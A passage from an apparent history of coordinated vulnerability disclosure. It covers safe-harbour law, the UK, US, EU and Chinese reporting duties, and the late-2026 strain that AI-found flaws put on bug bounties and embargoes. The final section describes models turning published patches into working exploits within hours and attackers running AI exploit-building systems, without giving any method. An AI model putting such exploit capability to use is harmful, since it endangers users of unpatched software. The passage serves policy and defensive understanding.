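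Thune called the late and missing notices "a big mistake". Manion told the same Senate hearing that the coordination had been "reasonably successful" but could have included more vendors and the federal government, according to MeriTalk's *Lawmakers Slam Private Sector for Meltdown and Spectre Secrecy*. He was judging it as a coordinator, for whom keeping a secret among rival companies for seven months was an achievement. Thune was speaking for people outside the group, who had to test and install difficult patches with no notice.

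FIRST had already published guidelines for cases involving many parties in the summer of 2017, during the Spectre embargo, and it revised them in 2020. Earlier policies had described one sequence from report to patch. The FIRST guidelines cover different situations, such as a leak during an embargo or attacks before a fix exists, and list the usual causes of each, how to prevent it and how to respond. If OpenSSL had built up contacts at its largest users before 2014, as FIRST advises, the Heartbleed warning might not have depended on personal connections. The guidelines let the parties decide whom to tell and whether to include governments.

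### Governments as conveners

The Dutch government made an early attempt to shape disclosure through voluntary guidance. In January 2013 its National Cyber Security Centre published a guideline inviting organisations to adopt a disclosure policy and promise not to go to the police about finders who followed it. Finders were to do no more than necessary to prove the flaw, and were not to copy or change data or leave a back door. The guideline suggested 60 days for repairing software and six months for hardware.

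An organisation's promise could not bind prosecutors, so in March 2013 the Dutch prosecution service told its staff how to treat such cases. Staff were to ask whether the hacker had served an important public interest, had gone further than necessary and could have used a milder method. The second question would have counted against Andrew Auernheimer, who harvested iPad owners' email addresses.

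In the United States, the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), part of the Commerce Department, asked for comments on cybersecurity problems in March 2015. In September it brought together vendors, researchers and civil-society groups to discuss disclosure. Moussouris thought the price of the ISO standard was one reason for the process. Participants split into three groups. One worked with FIRST on the guidelines for disclosures involving many parties, another wrote a template policy for industries where failures can injure people, and the third ran two surveys.

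NTIA's *Vulnerability Disclosure Attitudes and Actions* reports survey responses from 414 researchers and 285 vendors. Just over half of the researchers were in the United States, and the rest were spread over 50 countries. 92% of the researchers usually reported flaws to the vendor or through a third party, 4% usually published them directly, and 4% usually told nobody. More than a quarter had published a flaw because a vendor missed a deadline, and another 20% had considered it. Only 15% expected money, while 70% expected the vendor to keep them informed. Nearly all wanted to be told when the flaw was fixed, but only 58% had been.

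The survey's best-known figure is that 60% feared legal action. Respondents could choose from a list as many reasons for hesitation as came to mind when deciding whether to report. The 60% therefore measures worry, not how often companies threaten researchers or how often fear stops them from reporting. Most of those who chose legal action must also have been among the 92% who usually report. However, the organisers recruited people through the press, social media and personal contacts, and expected most respondents to know about disclosure already. Researchers too frightened to report a flaw were also less likely to fill in a questionnaire about it, so the true share who keep quiet is probably higher than 4%.

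NTIA's group sorted the responding vendors into more and less mature according to their practices. Some 76% of the mature vendors had examined their own procedures, but only two in five had looked at the ISO standards. Fewer than one in five of the less mature vendors had looked at them. Fewer than one in five mature vendors ran a bounty. Most companies that handled reports well in 2016 seem to have learned from experience rather than from the standards.

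### What safe harbour covers

Safe harbour has several parts because a researcher can break several laws in one project. The finder in the router example might buy the device, copy its software at home, and then test the maker's web service, which owners use to control the router from their phones.

Copying the software may mean breaking a digital lock, which the Digital Millennium Copyright Act forbids. The Librarian of Congress can grant exemptions for three years at a time, and in October 2015 granted one for good-faith security research on consumer devices, cars, implanted medical devices and voting machines. It took effect a year later for everything except voting machines. The 2018 version removed the limit to particular kinds of device. In 2021 the Librarian also dropped a condition that denied the exemption to anyone who broke another law, though those other laws still apply. The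 exemption covers breaking a lock but not supplying the tools, so it would not have helped Dmitry Sklyarov, whom prosecutors charged over a program for breaking such locks.

Testing a company's online systems without its authorisation can violate the US Computer Fraud and Abuse Act. In July 2017 the Justice Department's cyber-security unit published a framework for companies that wanted outsiders to test their systems. It advised them to state in plain language which systems people could test, which methods they could use, and how they should handle any personal data they found. A researcher who follows the company's rules has permission, so a prosecution or lawsuit under the Act is much less likely to succeed.

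A typical safe-harbour clause in a disclosure policy authorises testing under the policy, promises not to bring copyright claims for bypassing digital locks, and waives any terms of use that would forbid the research. The Justice Department also suggested that companies offer to make this permission known if a third party sues the researcher. But a company can give permission only for what it controls. If a router maker rents its servers from a cloud provider, its promise does not bind the provider.

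In 2021 the Supreme Court narrowed the Act itself. Nathan Van Buren, a police sergeant in Georgia, had taken money to look up a number plate in a database he was allowed to use for work. In *Van Buren v. United States*, the Court ruled by six votes to three that someone entitled to open a file does not break the Act by opening it for a bad reason. It compared access to a gate that is either up or down, but left open whether a written rule alone can close the gate. The ruling still makes it harder to treat a breach of a website's terms as a crime. It does not protect a researcher who gets past the router maker's login page without permission.

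In May 2022, the Justice Department told federal prosecutors not to charge good-faith security research under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act. It borrowed its definition from the copyright exemption for security research: the person must be testing for or correcting a flaw, must take care to avoid harm, and must use the results mainly to make products or their users safer. Someone who finds a flaw and demands money to keep quiet does not qualify. The policy is probably the most important of these changes for researchers without permission, but also the easiest to undo, because the department can rewrite it without Congress. It does not bind state prosecutors or other countries, and companies can still sue under the Act.

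### What a researcher still risks

Most of the threats researchers describe come from companies. Doe and Whittaker (2026), in *Under Pressure*, surveyed 90 security researchers and 22 journalists between December 2025 and January 2026. Of the researchers, 52% had received a legal threat. Among all respondents who said they or their employer had faced a legal threat, 79% described an email, call or other informal message and 69% a formal demand, such as a lawyer's letter. Only 8% mentioned a lawsuit and 8% a federal investigation.

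Doe and Whittaker advertised the survey online and expected people with relevant experiences to be more likely to respond. Many respondents also investigate criminal gangs or leaked data, so the figures do not show how often simply reporting a flaw leads to a threat. Still, the pattern suggests why the Justice Department's restraint helps less than one might hope. A lawyer's letter costs a company little, and the recipient must find a lawyer to learn whether it has any force. Of those threatened, 63% did not withdraw or change their work. Some of the others had no say because their employer did not want a fight. One researcher who delayed publication explained that without the company, "I wouldn't have had support to keep going". Fear had affected the work of 44% of all respondents, including some who had never been threatened.

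The copyright exemption also has to be renewed. disclose.io's *Policy Pulse* (2026), a bulletin from a project that promotes safe-harbour wording, reported in June that the exemption was up for renewal for 2027 to 2030, with petitions due by 24 August 2026. Portugal adopted a more durable protection in December 2025, when it amended its cybercrime law so that research meeting set conditions, including prompt reporting of the flaw, is no longer an offence.

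## Disclosure duties in law, 2018 to 2026

Safe-harbour promises limit lawsuits and prosecutions against finders. From 2018, governments also began telling vendors how to handle finders' reports. They started with internet-connected household devices, because their makers had the least experience of security research. The IoT Security Foundation, an industry body, checked more than 300 such companies in 2018 and found that fewer than one in ten had a public way to report a flaw.

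### Britain makes the contact address compulsory

In October 2018 the British government published a Code of Practice for Consumer IoT Security. IoT, the "internet of things", means everyday devices with a network connection. The second of the code's 13 guidelines was that companies "shall provide a public point of contact as part of a vulnerability disclosure policy". Despite the word "shall", the code was voluntary.

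The European Telecommunications Standards Institute (ETSI) based its June 2020 standard, EN 303 645, on the code. The standard requires makers to publish a policy with contact details and timelines for acknowledging reports and sending later updates. It only recommends acting on reports in a "timely manner", but a note gives 90 days as the conventional time for vendors to finish a software repair. Google's Project Zero had set the same 90-day period for its own researchers six years earlier.

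The code became law through the Product Security and Telecommunications Infrastructure (PSTI) Act 2022. According to Jones's *Cyber resilience reporting*, the regime has applied to consumer devices since 29 April 2024. Makers must publish at least one contact for security reports and say when they will acknowledge a report and send status updates. They may not charge for this information or ask for personal details in return. A maker that follows the matching parts of either the ETSI standard or ISO's disclosure standard complies automatically. Fines can reach £10 million or 4% of worldwide revenue, whichever is higher.

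The duty is narrow. Each manufacturer sets its own timetable, so a router maker could lawfully promise to acknowledge reports within a month and send a status update twice a year. It must state how long it will supply security updates, but it chooses the period. The regime does not require it to fix a particular flaw, and does not prevent it from suing the person who reported one.

### The United States starts with its own purchases

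The US government began with its own systems. CISA's Binding Operational Directive 20-01, issued in September 2020, gave civilian agencies 90 days to publish a disclosure policy covering at least one internet-accessible system. Agencies then had to keep adding systems so that, two years after the directive, the policy covered every internet-accessible system. Staff who had never handled an outsider's report could start with one system and gain experience before the policy expanded.

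The directive protected finders more than the British regime did, because its safe harbour obliged agencies "to not recommend or pursue legal action" over good-faith research and to treat that research as authorised. But it did not cover the Defense Department or the intelligence agencies, and it placed no duty on private companies.

Congress used federal purchasing rules to impose disclosure duties on private companies, but only those that sell to the government. The IoT Cybersecurity Improvement Act of December 2020 required the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) to write guidelines on receiving, coordinating and publishing reports of flaws in agencies' systems, including connected devices. The guidelines had to match ISO's two standards "to the maximum extent practicable", and they also applied to contractors. From December 2022, agencies could not buy a connected device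 without a waiver if using it would break the NIST rules. NIST had 180 days to write the disclosure guidelines but published the final version in May 2023, almost two years late.

Medical devices have the strictest American rule. In 2016 guidance, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) said it would not insist on a formal report of a dangerous flaw if nobody had come to serious harm, the maker warned customers within 30 days and fixed the flaw within 60, and the maker belonged to a group that shared such information. In December 2022 Congress made part of what the FDA had encouraged a condition of sale. A company seeking approval for a device that contains software and can connect to the internet must give the FDA a plan for dealing with flaws found after sale, "including coordinated vulnerability disclosure and related procedures". Since October 2023 the FDA has been able to turn away applications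 that lack this plan. The FDA therefore has the most influence before a device reaches any patient, whereas a fine would come only after something had gone wrong.

### A coordinator in every EU country

The EU's NIS2 Directive, also of December 2022, requires organisations in sectors such as energy, transport and health to manage their security risks through measures that include "vulnerability handling and disclosure". Each member state must also name a computer security incident response team (CSIRT) as its national coordinator for vulnerability reports. The coordinator helps finders reach vendors, accepts anonymous reports and negotiates publication dates. CERT/CC had done this work since 1988 without a legal requirement to do so.

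Member states had until October 2024 to write NIS2 into national law, and most missed the deadline. The directive left each country to decide whether a finder who contacts the coordinator is safe from prosecution.

### The Cyber Resilience Act

The EU adopted the Cyber Resilience Act in October 2024. It covers most software and connected hardware sold in the EU, although cars and medical devices have their own rules. *Get Ready*, a law firm's guide by Werry, Kerr-Shaw and colleagues, notes that the Act covers free apps and the online services a product needs to work. Most of the Act applies from 11 December 2027.

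From that date, according to the text on EUR-Lex, the EU's online law library, manufacturers must "put in place and enforce a policy on coordinated vulnerability disclosure". They must provide an address for reports and supply free security updates for at least five years, or for the product's expected life if that is shorter. After releasing an update, they must publish a description of the flaw, its severity and what users should do. This makes it unlawful to fix a flaw without telling users, though a manufacturer with good reason may delay the description until users have had a chance to install the update. Project Zero's extra 30 days were also meant to give users time to install updates.

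The Cyber Resilience Act (CRA) requires makers to deal with flaws "without delay", in proportion to the risk, but sets no deadline in days for repairs. *FAQs on the CRA*, the European Commission's answers to common questions, gives three examples. A smart-home hub that strangers can take over remotely may need an immediate patch. If a router contains a library with a dangerous flaw in functions the router never uses, the maker can record the problem and remove the library in its next regular release. A printer flaw that an attacker can exploit only by opening the case and soldering wires to the circuit board may need no more than a note to customers. A finder who reported the router library and heard that no patch was coming might feel ignored, but the maker would have complied with the law.

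The Act describes what the disclosure policy should contain only in a recital, part of its explanatory preamble. The recital describes a process that lets the maker diagnose and repair a flaw before anyone publishes the details. This is close to what Microsoft means by "coordinated", and it does not cover what should happen if the maker is slow. But the policy does not bind finders, so Project Zero can still publish when its own deadline expires.

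### Reports to the authorities

Part of the Act has applied since 11 September 2026. A maker that learns of an "actively exploited vulnerability" in its product must tell its national CSIRT and ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency. *Vulnerability Coordination* (2024) highlights this duty as one of the Act's new mandates, and Werry and colleagues call it novel because vendors had mostly shared such information voluntarily. ENISA's *Frequently Asked Questions* quotes the legal definition, which requires reliable evidence that a malicious actor has exploited the flaw in a system without the owner's permission. Makers must also report severe incidents, such as an attacker slipping malicious code into their updates.

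Suppose the router maker from the earlier examples is based in Ireland. On Monday 9 November 2026 a customer complains that unknown programs are running on its routers. By 9 a.m. on Tuesday the maker's engineers are fairly sure that someone is using the overlong-password flaw to log in. They don't have a patch yet, and release one on 30 November.

| Stage | Legal limit | In the example | What the maker has to send |
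|---|---|---|---|
| Early warning | 24 hours after becoming aware | Wednesday 11 November, 9 a.m. | that attackers are exploiting a flaw in this product, and where in the EU it is sold |
| Notification | 72 hours after becoming aware | Friday 13 November, 9 a.m. | the general nature of the flaw and the attack, and any protective steps |
| Final report | 14 days after a corrective or mitigating measure is available | Monday 14 December | severity, impact, details of the fix and anything known about the attacker |

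The maker must also warn affected users. It does not have to give them technical details that would help other attackers, according to Mondaq's *CRA Reporting Obligations*, which summarises the Commission's guidance. The final report could be due sooner than the table shows. If the maker tells customers on 12 November to switch off remote login, that is arguably a "mitigating measure", and the report would be due on 26 November, before the patch exists.

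The clock in this example starts on Tuesday morning because the engineers have "a sufficient degree of certainty" by then, even though they have not finished investigating. They could not have delayed it by leaving Monday's complaint unread for a week, since the guidance expects an immediate first assessment of every signal. The guidance does not require weekend staff, and a complaint that arrives on Saturday but goes unnoticed until Monday does not start the clock on Saturday.

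If a login library used by forty manufacturers has a flaw, each manufacturer must report the flaw once it confirms that its own product is affected, according to NCSC Ireland's *EU Cyber Resilience Act*. The reporting duty also covers products that were on sale before the Act.

Suppose instead that no customer complains, but a researcher finds the same flaw, proves it on a router bought for the purpose and writes to the maker. However severe the flaw is, the maker does not have to notify anyone, because nobody malicious has used it and the Act's preamble expressly excludes flaws found in good-faith testing. Under this rule, Intel would not have had to report Spectre and Meltdown in 2017, since it knew of no attacks. If the maker later learns that a criminal is using the flaw, the 24-hour reporting deadline starts then.

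The Act already requires makers to report exploited flaws but will not require them to repair those flaws until December 2027, although Werry and colleagues expect reporting to add pressure for a fix. Fines for breaking either duty can reach €15 million or 2.5% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. The Act exempts small firms from fines for missing the 24-hour deadline, and exempts open-source stewards, such as the foundations that support open-source projects, from all fines. The stewards' reporting duty begins in December 2027.

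Jones, who advises customers of the security company Tanium, worries that in many firms the engineers drafting the 24-hour early warning are the same people trying to stop the attack. The warning is short, so it should usually be little work for a large vendor. It will be harder for a company with three engineers and a flaw it does not yet understand.

### The reporting platform

Manufacturers send these reports through ENISA's website, the Single Reporting Platform. It was not yet live on 29 June 2026, according to cyberresilienceact.eu's *ENISA's Single Reporting Platform Was Still Not Live* (2026). ENISA published the address on 10 September and opened the site the next day, when the duty began, so manufacturers could not try the live system beforehand.

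The maker chooses which national CSIRT receives its report, normally the one in the country where it makes most of its security decisions. That team passes the report to its counterparts in the other countries where the product is sold. If the maker picks the wrong country, the authorities may invalidate the report, and the maker then has to file again. Markovic (2026), in *ENISA launched the CRA Single Reporting Platform for actively exploited vulnerabilities*, noted that the first release was available only in English and had no programming interface, so makers had to type every notification into a web form.

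Two gaps in the platform matter more for the history of disclosure. The Act lets anyone, including a researcher, voluntarily report any flaw to a CSIRT or to ENISA, but the platform could not yet accept these reports. In October, ENISA was still telling non-manufacturers to contact their national CSIRT directly. The site also miscounted the second deadline, placing it 48 hours after the early warning. If the Irish router maker had become aware at 9 a.m. on Tuesday and filed its early warning an hour later, the site would have shown the next report as due at 10 a.m. on Thursday, although the law allowed until 9 a.m. on Friday. The mistake was harmless to anyone who knew the law, and ENISA promised to correct it.

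If the reporting platform fails, makers wait and file when it returns. Ireland's national centre accepts urgent warnings by email during an outage, but these do not count as the legally required report. ENISA's *Single Reporting Platform (SRP)* records an upgrade to version 1.3 on 4 November 2026. Evidence on whether the reports help will take longer. ENISA's first study of trends and the Commission's assessment of the platform are due by September 2028.

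### China's two-day rule

China's Regulations on the Management of Network Product Security Vulnerabilities took effect on 1 September 2021, three years before the EU adopted the Cyber Resilience Act. They require a vendor to report a flaw in its product to the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology within two days of learning about it, whether or not anyone has exploited it.

In the original router example, the finder reports the flaw on day 0, an attacker finds it on day 40 and the patch comes out on day 60. The Chinese ministry would know by day 2, 58 days before the patch. A European CSIRT would know on day 41 at the earliest, and only if the maker noticed the attack.

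Unlike the European Act, the Chinese rules also bind finders. Finders may not publish a flaw before the vendor has a remedy unless they have consulted the vendor and told the authorities. They may not release tools built to exploit a flaw, or pass an unpublished flaw to any organisation or person abroad except the vendor. Older voluntary policies had similar terms, asking finders to wait and to withhold exploits. The Chinese government made such terms mandatory and required that it receive an early copy of each report.

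The ministry's treatment of Alibaba's cloud business shows how that order can conflict with ordinary coordination. In November 2021 an engineer there found Log4Shell, a severe flaw in a logging library used across the internet, and reported it privately to the Apache Software Foundation, which maintains the library. Western guidelines had recommended this kind of private report since 2000. In December the ministry suspended a partnership with the company for six months because it had not told the ministry promptly.

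Outsiders suspect that Chinese intelligence agencies use the reports. In a 2023 study for the Atlantic Council, a US think tank, Dakota Cary and Kristin Del Rosso traced how the ministry shares the reports with other bodies, including one that belongs to the Ministry of State Security. This shows that the Ministry of State Security has access to the reports, but not that any reported flaw was used in an attack.

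### The 2023 objection

The Commission's 2022 draft of the Cyber Resilience Act already required manufacturers to report exploited flaws within 24 hours. Two open letters criticised this requirement in 2023. Eleven digital-rights and open-source groups signed the first, EDRi's *Make vulnerability disclosure in the Cyber Resilience Act more secure, not less* (2023), in June. According to EFF, 56 experts from organisations including Google, Panasonic and Trend Micro signed the second in October.

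The experts' letter, published as R Street Institute's *Coalition Letter Urging Reconsideration of the Vulnerability Disclosure Requirements* (2023), warned of three dangers. Dozens of agencies would hold an up-to-date list of software with unfixed flaws, and the draft did not stop them from using it for spying. Attackers would try to steal the list. Finders might also stop reporting flaws, and vendors might stop welcoming reports, if each report set off a round of government notices. *Balancing risk*, from the industry group Cybersecurity Tech Accord, made a similar complaint about the EU draft and a US bill of the same year.

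The second danger had a precedent in 2017, when criminals and state hackers attacked hundreds of thousands of computers with an exploit leaked from the US National Security Agency. The agency had collected working exploits, however, while a CSIRT would receive a short description of a flaw. The experts answered that a skilled person can reconstruct a flaw just from knowing that it exists. Halvar Flake's close guess at the DNS flaw in 2008 suggests that they were right about some flaws.

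The third danger rested partly on loose drafting, which lawmakers corrected by excluding good-faith research.

The experts wanted makers to report only flaws that users could protect themselves against, and to do so within 72 hours of a fix becoming public. EDRi wanted makers to have a reasonable time before giving governments the details, and cited 90 days as typical. Lawmakers kept the 24-hour deadline but addressed the concern about detail by letting makers withhold the full description, normally until a fix or workaround exists.

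They also limited how widely a report is shared. Where no remedy is available, the authorities must share information on a need-to-know basis. The CSIRT that first receives a report may delay sending it to other countries for security reasons, for example while a finder and a vendor are still coordinating a release. ENISA's *CRA Single Reporting Platform Factsheet* (2026) notes that a separate regulation, 2026/881, sets the conditions for such a delay. In rarer cases, ENISA receives only an outline at first. The maker can ask for a delay but cannot impose one, and it must still file its report on time.

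The experts' clearest request was for an explicit ban on using reported flaws "for intelligence, surveillance, or offensive purposes". The articles that create the reporting system contain no such ban. A national CSIRT could therefore pass a report to its country's intelligence service without breaking those articles, although other national rules might forbid it. EDRi had warned that other governments could copy a European law requiring early reports. China already required such reports, but the lack of a ban in the European law makes it harder to object to China's law.

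Whether the duty makes users safer depends on how likely a leak is and how much the authorities can do with a warning. The earlier rough estimate assumed one attacker before publication and 100 afterwards. Suppose the Irish maker's patch takes 20 days and the warning lets the authorities prevent half of the first attacker's damage. That saves 10 attacker-days. If the report leaks immediately, 100 other attackers get 20 days each, or 2,000 attacker-days, so the duty helps only if the chance of a leak is below 0.5%. If the first attacker is a capable gang with a weight of 50, the warning saves 500 attacker-days and the duty helps as long as the chance of a leak is below 25%.

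By this calculation, reporting is the better choice when the attacker is dangerous and the authorities can act, for example by telling hospitals to disconnect a product. China's rule is harder to defend on security grounds because, when nobody is exploiting a flaw, an early report to the state prevents no current damage, and any leak does harm with no benefit to offset it.

### What the laws left alone

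The table sets out what each law copied from existing practice, what it added, and what it still leaves to vendors and finders.

| Law | Taken from the norm | Added | Left voluntary |
|---|---|---|---|
| UK device regime, 2024 | public contact, acknowledgement, updates to the finder | fines | repair of any given flaw, response times, safe harbour |
| US directive 20-01, 2020 | disclosure policy, safe harbour, anonymous reports | timetable for covering every public system | payment; everything outside civilian agencies |
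| US medical device law, 2022 | disclosure procedures, patches | a plan as a condition of approval | publication dates, safe harbour, payment |
| EU NIS2 Directive, 2022 | a trusted go-between, negotiated dates | an official coordinator in each country | use of the coordinator by finders, payment |
| EU Cyber Resilience Act, 2024 | disclosure policy, contact address, advisory after a fix | 24-hour reports of exploited flaws, years of free updates, fines | publication dates, safe harbour, payment |
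| Chinese rules, 2021 | private report to the vendor, no exploit code | state notice within two days, limits on publication and sharing abroad | payment |

Legislators found it easiest to copy practices an inspector can check, such as listing a contact on a web page. They mostly did not regulate publication dates or finders' legal protection. Only China set by law when a finder may publish, and its rule favors vendors. The Cyber Resilience Act encourages but does not require member states to shield researchers from prosecution and civil claims.

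No law in the table requires a bounty. The preamble to the Cyber Resilience Act says that manufacturers "should be able to" reward finders, because information about flaws in popular products can fetch high prices on the black market. The Chinese rules also encourage vendors to pay finders. Requiring bounties would be harder than requiring a contact address, because a legislator would have to decide what a flaw is worth and who judges its severity, and a small manufacturer might receive more bad reports than it could read.

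## AI-found flaws strain bounties and deadlines, 2024 to 2026

The curl project, which makes a free data-transfer program included in many other products, became the best-known case of a small vendor receiving more bad reports than it could read. Its founder, Daniel Stenberg, had offered a bounty through HackerOne since April 2019. From early 2024, his team complained about reports, generated with AI chatbots, of flaws that curl did not have. Meanwhile, other people were using AI tools to find real flaws faster than anyone could fix them. Maintainers can discard a false report after checking it, but they have to fix a real flaw before an attacker finds it.

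### False reports

Before 2025, more than 15% of the reports to curl's bounty described a real vulnerability. In 2025 fewer than 5% did, and the number of reports was double that of 2024, according to Computer Weekly's *Vulnerability reports* (2026). At those rates, if the team had found more than 15 flaws in 100 reports in 2024, it would have had to read 200 reports in 2025 to find fewer than ten.

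Each bad report also took longer to reject. Stenberg said bad reports used to be easy to spot, but now many were long, detailed and plausible at first. When he asked a question, some senders pasted it into a chatbot and sent back its answer. He ended the bounty on 31 January 2026. His announcement, *The end of the curl bug-bounty* (daniel.haxx.se, 2026), called this an attempt to reduce "terror reporting". He was not against AI tools as such. *curl Removes Bug Bounties* notes that he knew of more than a hundred good AI-assisted reports that had led to corrections.

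Google's bounty programme for the open-source software it releases, such as the Go programming language, stopped accepting reports of product flaws on 1 October 2026. Google said that automated submissions had risen sharply and the vast majority were invalid (Markovic, 2026, *AI slop submissions force Google to freeze its open-source bug bounty*). It promised an update in early 2027 and is meanwhile directing people to its other programmes, including one that pays for security improvements to its open-source projects. Mozilla's volunteers had asked in 2004 why nobody paid for that kind of work.

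Apple limited how many reports one researcher can have open at once. Anyone who reaches the limit must wait 30 days or ask for a higher one. *AI is flooding Apple with fake bug reports*, by Sims, describes how this affected Bynario, a seven-person security team that had reported eight exploits to Apple in 2025. In 2026 the team used ChatGPT to find more than 50 in three weeks, but the limit initially stopped it from reporting five of them. One gave an attacker full control of a Mac through its screen-sharing feature and was worth up to $200,000 on the black market. Apple contacted the team after the delay. The limit restricts good teams that suddenly become much more productive as much as it restricts careless senders.

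Other remedies have similar drawbacks. Michael Daniel, who runs the Cyber Threat Alliance, an industry group, suggested lower rewards. Katie Moussouris doubted this would be enough, because AI labour is so cheap that any payment can be an incentive. Lower rewards also give skilled finders more reason to sell elsewhere. In July 2026 GitHub, which hosts much of the world's open-source code, split its bounty into a public and a private programme (Hale (2026), in *GitHub restructures bug bounty program following flood of AI-generated reports*).

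Maintainers have also discussed a refundable deposit. If a valid report earns $500 and a careless sender is right 5% of the time, each report is worth $25 on average and costs almost nothing to produce. If the sender also had to put down $30 and lost it when the report was wrong, they would lose an average of $3.50 per report. A finder who is right 90% of the time would still make $447 on average. But a deposit would discourage people who find a flaw by accident and want nothing for reporting it. Identity checks would stop banned senders from returning under new names, but they would also exclude anonymous finders, whose reports US agencies have to accept.

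HackerOne recommends filtering reports with AI tools and human reviewers before the customer sees them. Its co-founder Michiel Prins told Computer Weekly that curl's experience looked different from that of many other programmes, because open-source projects have small teams and little protection from a surge of reports. HackerOne has a commercial interest because it sells this filtering, but a company with paid reviewers can probably cope better than a few volunteers. Even for Apple, which also uses AI to sort its reports, checking a report still takes far more human effort than generating one.

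### Real flaws, and what happens to them

By the summer of 2026, the number of real flaws had also become a problem. According to Sims, Chrome's latest two versions together fixed more than 1,000 flaws, more than the previous 23 releases combined.

The most detailed public record comes from the AI company Anthropic, which uses its Claude models to search open-source software for flaws and publishes a running count of the results. The table gives the figures for 2 November 2026 from Anthropic (2026), with definitions from Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026).

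| Figure | What Anthropic counted | What remains unknown |
|---|---|---|
| 37,966 candidates | every distinct crash or suspected flaw the models produced | how many are real |
| 6,376 reviewed | candidates that outside security firms examined | whether the other 31,590 are as good |
| 6,009 confirmed | reviewed candidates that the firms judged real | how many were new, or worth fixing |
| 5,087 reported | 1,862 sent after outside review and 3,225 sent directly | how many of the 3,225 are false |
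| 3,635 acknowledged | reports that got a reply from a maintainer | whether the maintainer agreed |
| 629 patched | flaws with a fix released after the report | how many users have installed it |

The firms confirmed 94.2% of the candidates they reviewed, far above curl's 5%. That rate may not hold for all the candidates, because the firms had reviewed only one in six and Anthropic prioritises the most serious ones. The firms also counted a flaw as real even if someone had already reported it or the maintainer was unlikely to fix it. The rate does not cover the 3,225 reports, 63% of the total, that went out without outside review, some at maintainers' request.

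Anthropic considers patches a more reliable measure, though a slow one. Maintainers had patched about one in eight of the reported flaws. That could mean they are overwhelmed, many reports are recent, or they don't think the rest are worth fixing. Some reports were also repeats, and three of the totals fell between October and November because Anthropic stopped counting the many findings that duplicated others.

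In June the dashboard had shown 23,019 candidates, 1,596 reports and 97 patches, according to the Atlantic Council's *New AI models are pushing open-source security to its limits*. Over roughly five months, the models added about 15,000 candidates, Anthropic sent about 3,500 more reports, and maintainers released 532 more patches. At that pace, maintainers would need about three and a half years to fix the 4,458 reported but unpatched flaws, even if no more arrived. That estimate is probably too pessimistic, because patching has sped up since the spring. Still, people are clearly the slowest part of both reporting and patching. Anthropic says that it and its partners have confirmed many flaws that they lack the capacity to report.

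The security company VulnCheck pointed out a gap between Anthropic's policy and its practice. At the time, Anthropic gave maintainers 90 days before publication. In June, Garrity's *Observations on Anthropic's Vulnerability Disclosure Ledger* reported that ten flaws had passed that deadline unpublished and that 168 more would reach it within a month. The dashboard listed a hash for each finding, so outsiders could see that the findings existed but not what they were. Charlie Miller had once used the same method to prove he possessed an exploit. Garrity also found the policy contradictory. Under one sentence, Anthropic would share details after 90 days or once a patch came out, whichever was first, but under another it would wait 45 days after the patch.

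By November the dashboard listed 95 public CVE records, including one that Garrity had noticed was missing. Anthropic gave maintainers another 30 days for serious flaws that had already passed the 90-day deadline, according to Infosecurity Magazine. The extension helped maintainers who were trying to keep up, but it weakened the deadline, which Project Zero had enforced in 2014 by refusing Microsoft extra time.

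The public catalogues were already under strain. In early 2024 the US National Vulnerability Database, which adds severity scores and lists of affected products to CVE entries, fell months behind. In April 2025 MITRE's contract to run the CVE Program came within a day of expiring before CISA extended it. By November 2026 VulnCheck had counted 100,000 new vulnerabilities for the year, more than double the total for 2025, according to ITPro's *Companies will be given 30-day patch deadlines*. Defenders who once read every new entry for a product now need a way to choose which ones to read, but the database that helped them choose has trouble keeping up.

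### Why embargoes are harder to keep

The older estimates of rediscovery, from under 6% to about 20% a year, describe people searching by hand or with the tools of 2017. People who give similar models the same code will probably find many of the same flaws. Anthropic says it is seeing more rediscovery as models improve, but has not published a rate. Garrity noticed that maintainers had patched several of Anthropic's findings before Anthropic reported them, and that another company had already found and fixed one OpenSSL flaw. Greg Kroah-Hartman, who maintains the stable versions of the Linux kernel, said different groups now report the same flaw within days, before a fix is in place.

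Released patches also reveal flaws more readily than they used to. Working out a flaw by comparing old and new code once took skill and time. *Measuring LLMs' impact on N-day exploits* (Xiao, Abbott and colleagues, June 2026) describes the patch as a roadmap to the flaw. According to the Atlantic Council's summary of Anthropic's results, the company's Mythos Preview model turned recently disclosed Firefox and Windows flaws into working exploits within hours, for about $2,000 each. That is a tenth of the lowest price Miller recorded in 2007 for a "weaponized" exploit, though his buyers were paying for unpatched flaws.

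Attackers are using such tools. In November Google's Threat Intelligence Group reported finding an exposed server with exploit_agent, an attackers' system built to research flaws and turn them into weapons. ITPro also reported that Google's researchers thought they had found the first zero-day exploit made with AI. These cases don't show how common such attacks are.

Two Linux flaws in spring 2026 show how an embargo can fail even when nobody inside it leaks the details. Both let an ordinary user take complete control of a machine. The security firm Theori found "Copy Fail" with the help of its own AI tools and reported it to the kernel developers on 23 March. The developers put the fix into the public code on 1 April, but Theori did not announce the flaw until 29 April. A working exploit was online within a day, and by 30 April there were reports of attacks, according to UCLA (2026).

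So for four weeks anyone could read the fix, while most Linux distributors did not know that it mattered. Will Dormann, a vulnerability analyst, blamed Theori for contacting only the kernel developers. The flaw had a CVE number, but the kernel team gives one to nearly every bug, so it was easy to miss. On the oss-security mailing list, a critic called the affair a "pretty disastrous disclosure" and said the kernel's process seemed hostile. Kroah-Hartman asked whether it was hostile to distributors that do not follow the stable kernel releases. He said elsewhere that nobody had told the kernel team about the planned website and exploit. Josh Bressers of VulnCheck replied that a finder's disclosure plan should include such an announcement.

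"Dirty Frag" was a pair of similar flaws. According to Help Net Security's *Dirty Frag* (2026), Hyunwoo Kim reported them privately on 29 and 30 April and sent fixes to a public mailing list for kernel developers. On 7 May he gave the details to the distributors' private list, under an embargo until 12 May. The same day, an outsider published an exploit for one of the flaws. Kim then released everything with the distributors' agreement, although the other flaw had no patch.

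*Copy Fail 2 / Dirty Frag* (SiCk, 2026) explains that another researcher had publicly remarked that the new fix resembled Copy Fail. SiCk, the outsider, then read the fix, worked out the attack and published it, breaking no promise because SiCk did not know that an embargo existed. SiCk told iTnews that no AI was involved (*Parallel bug discovery triggers premature Linux LPE disclosure*). The case is therefore evidence that public fixes can reveal attacks, not that AI rediscovers flaws, but a model that can read a fix as well as SiCk did makes the same accident far more likely.

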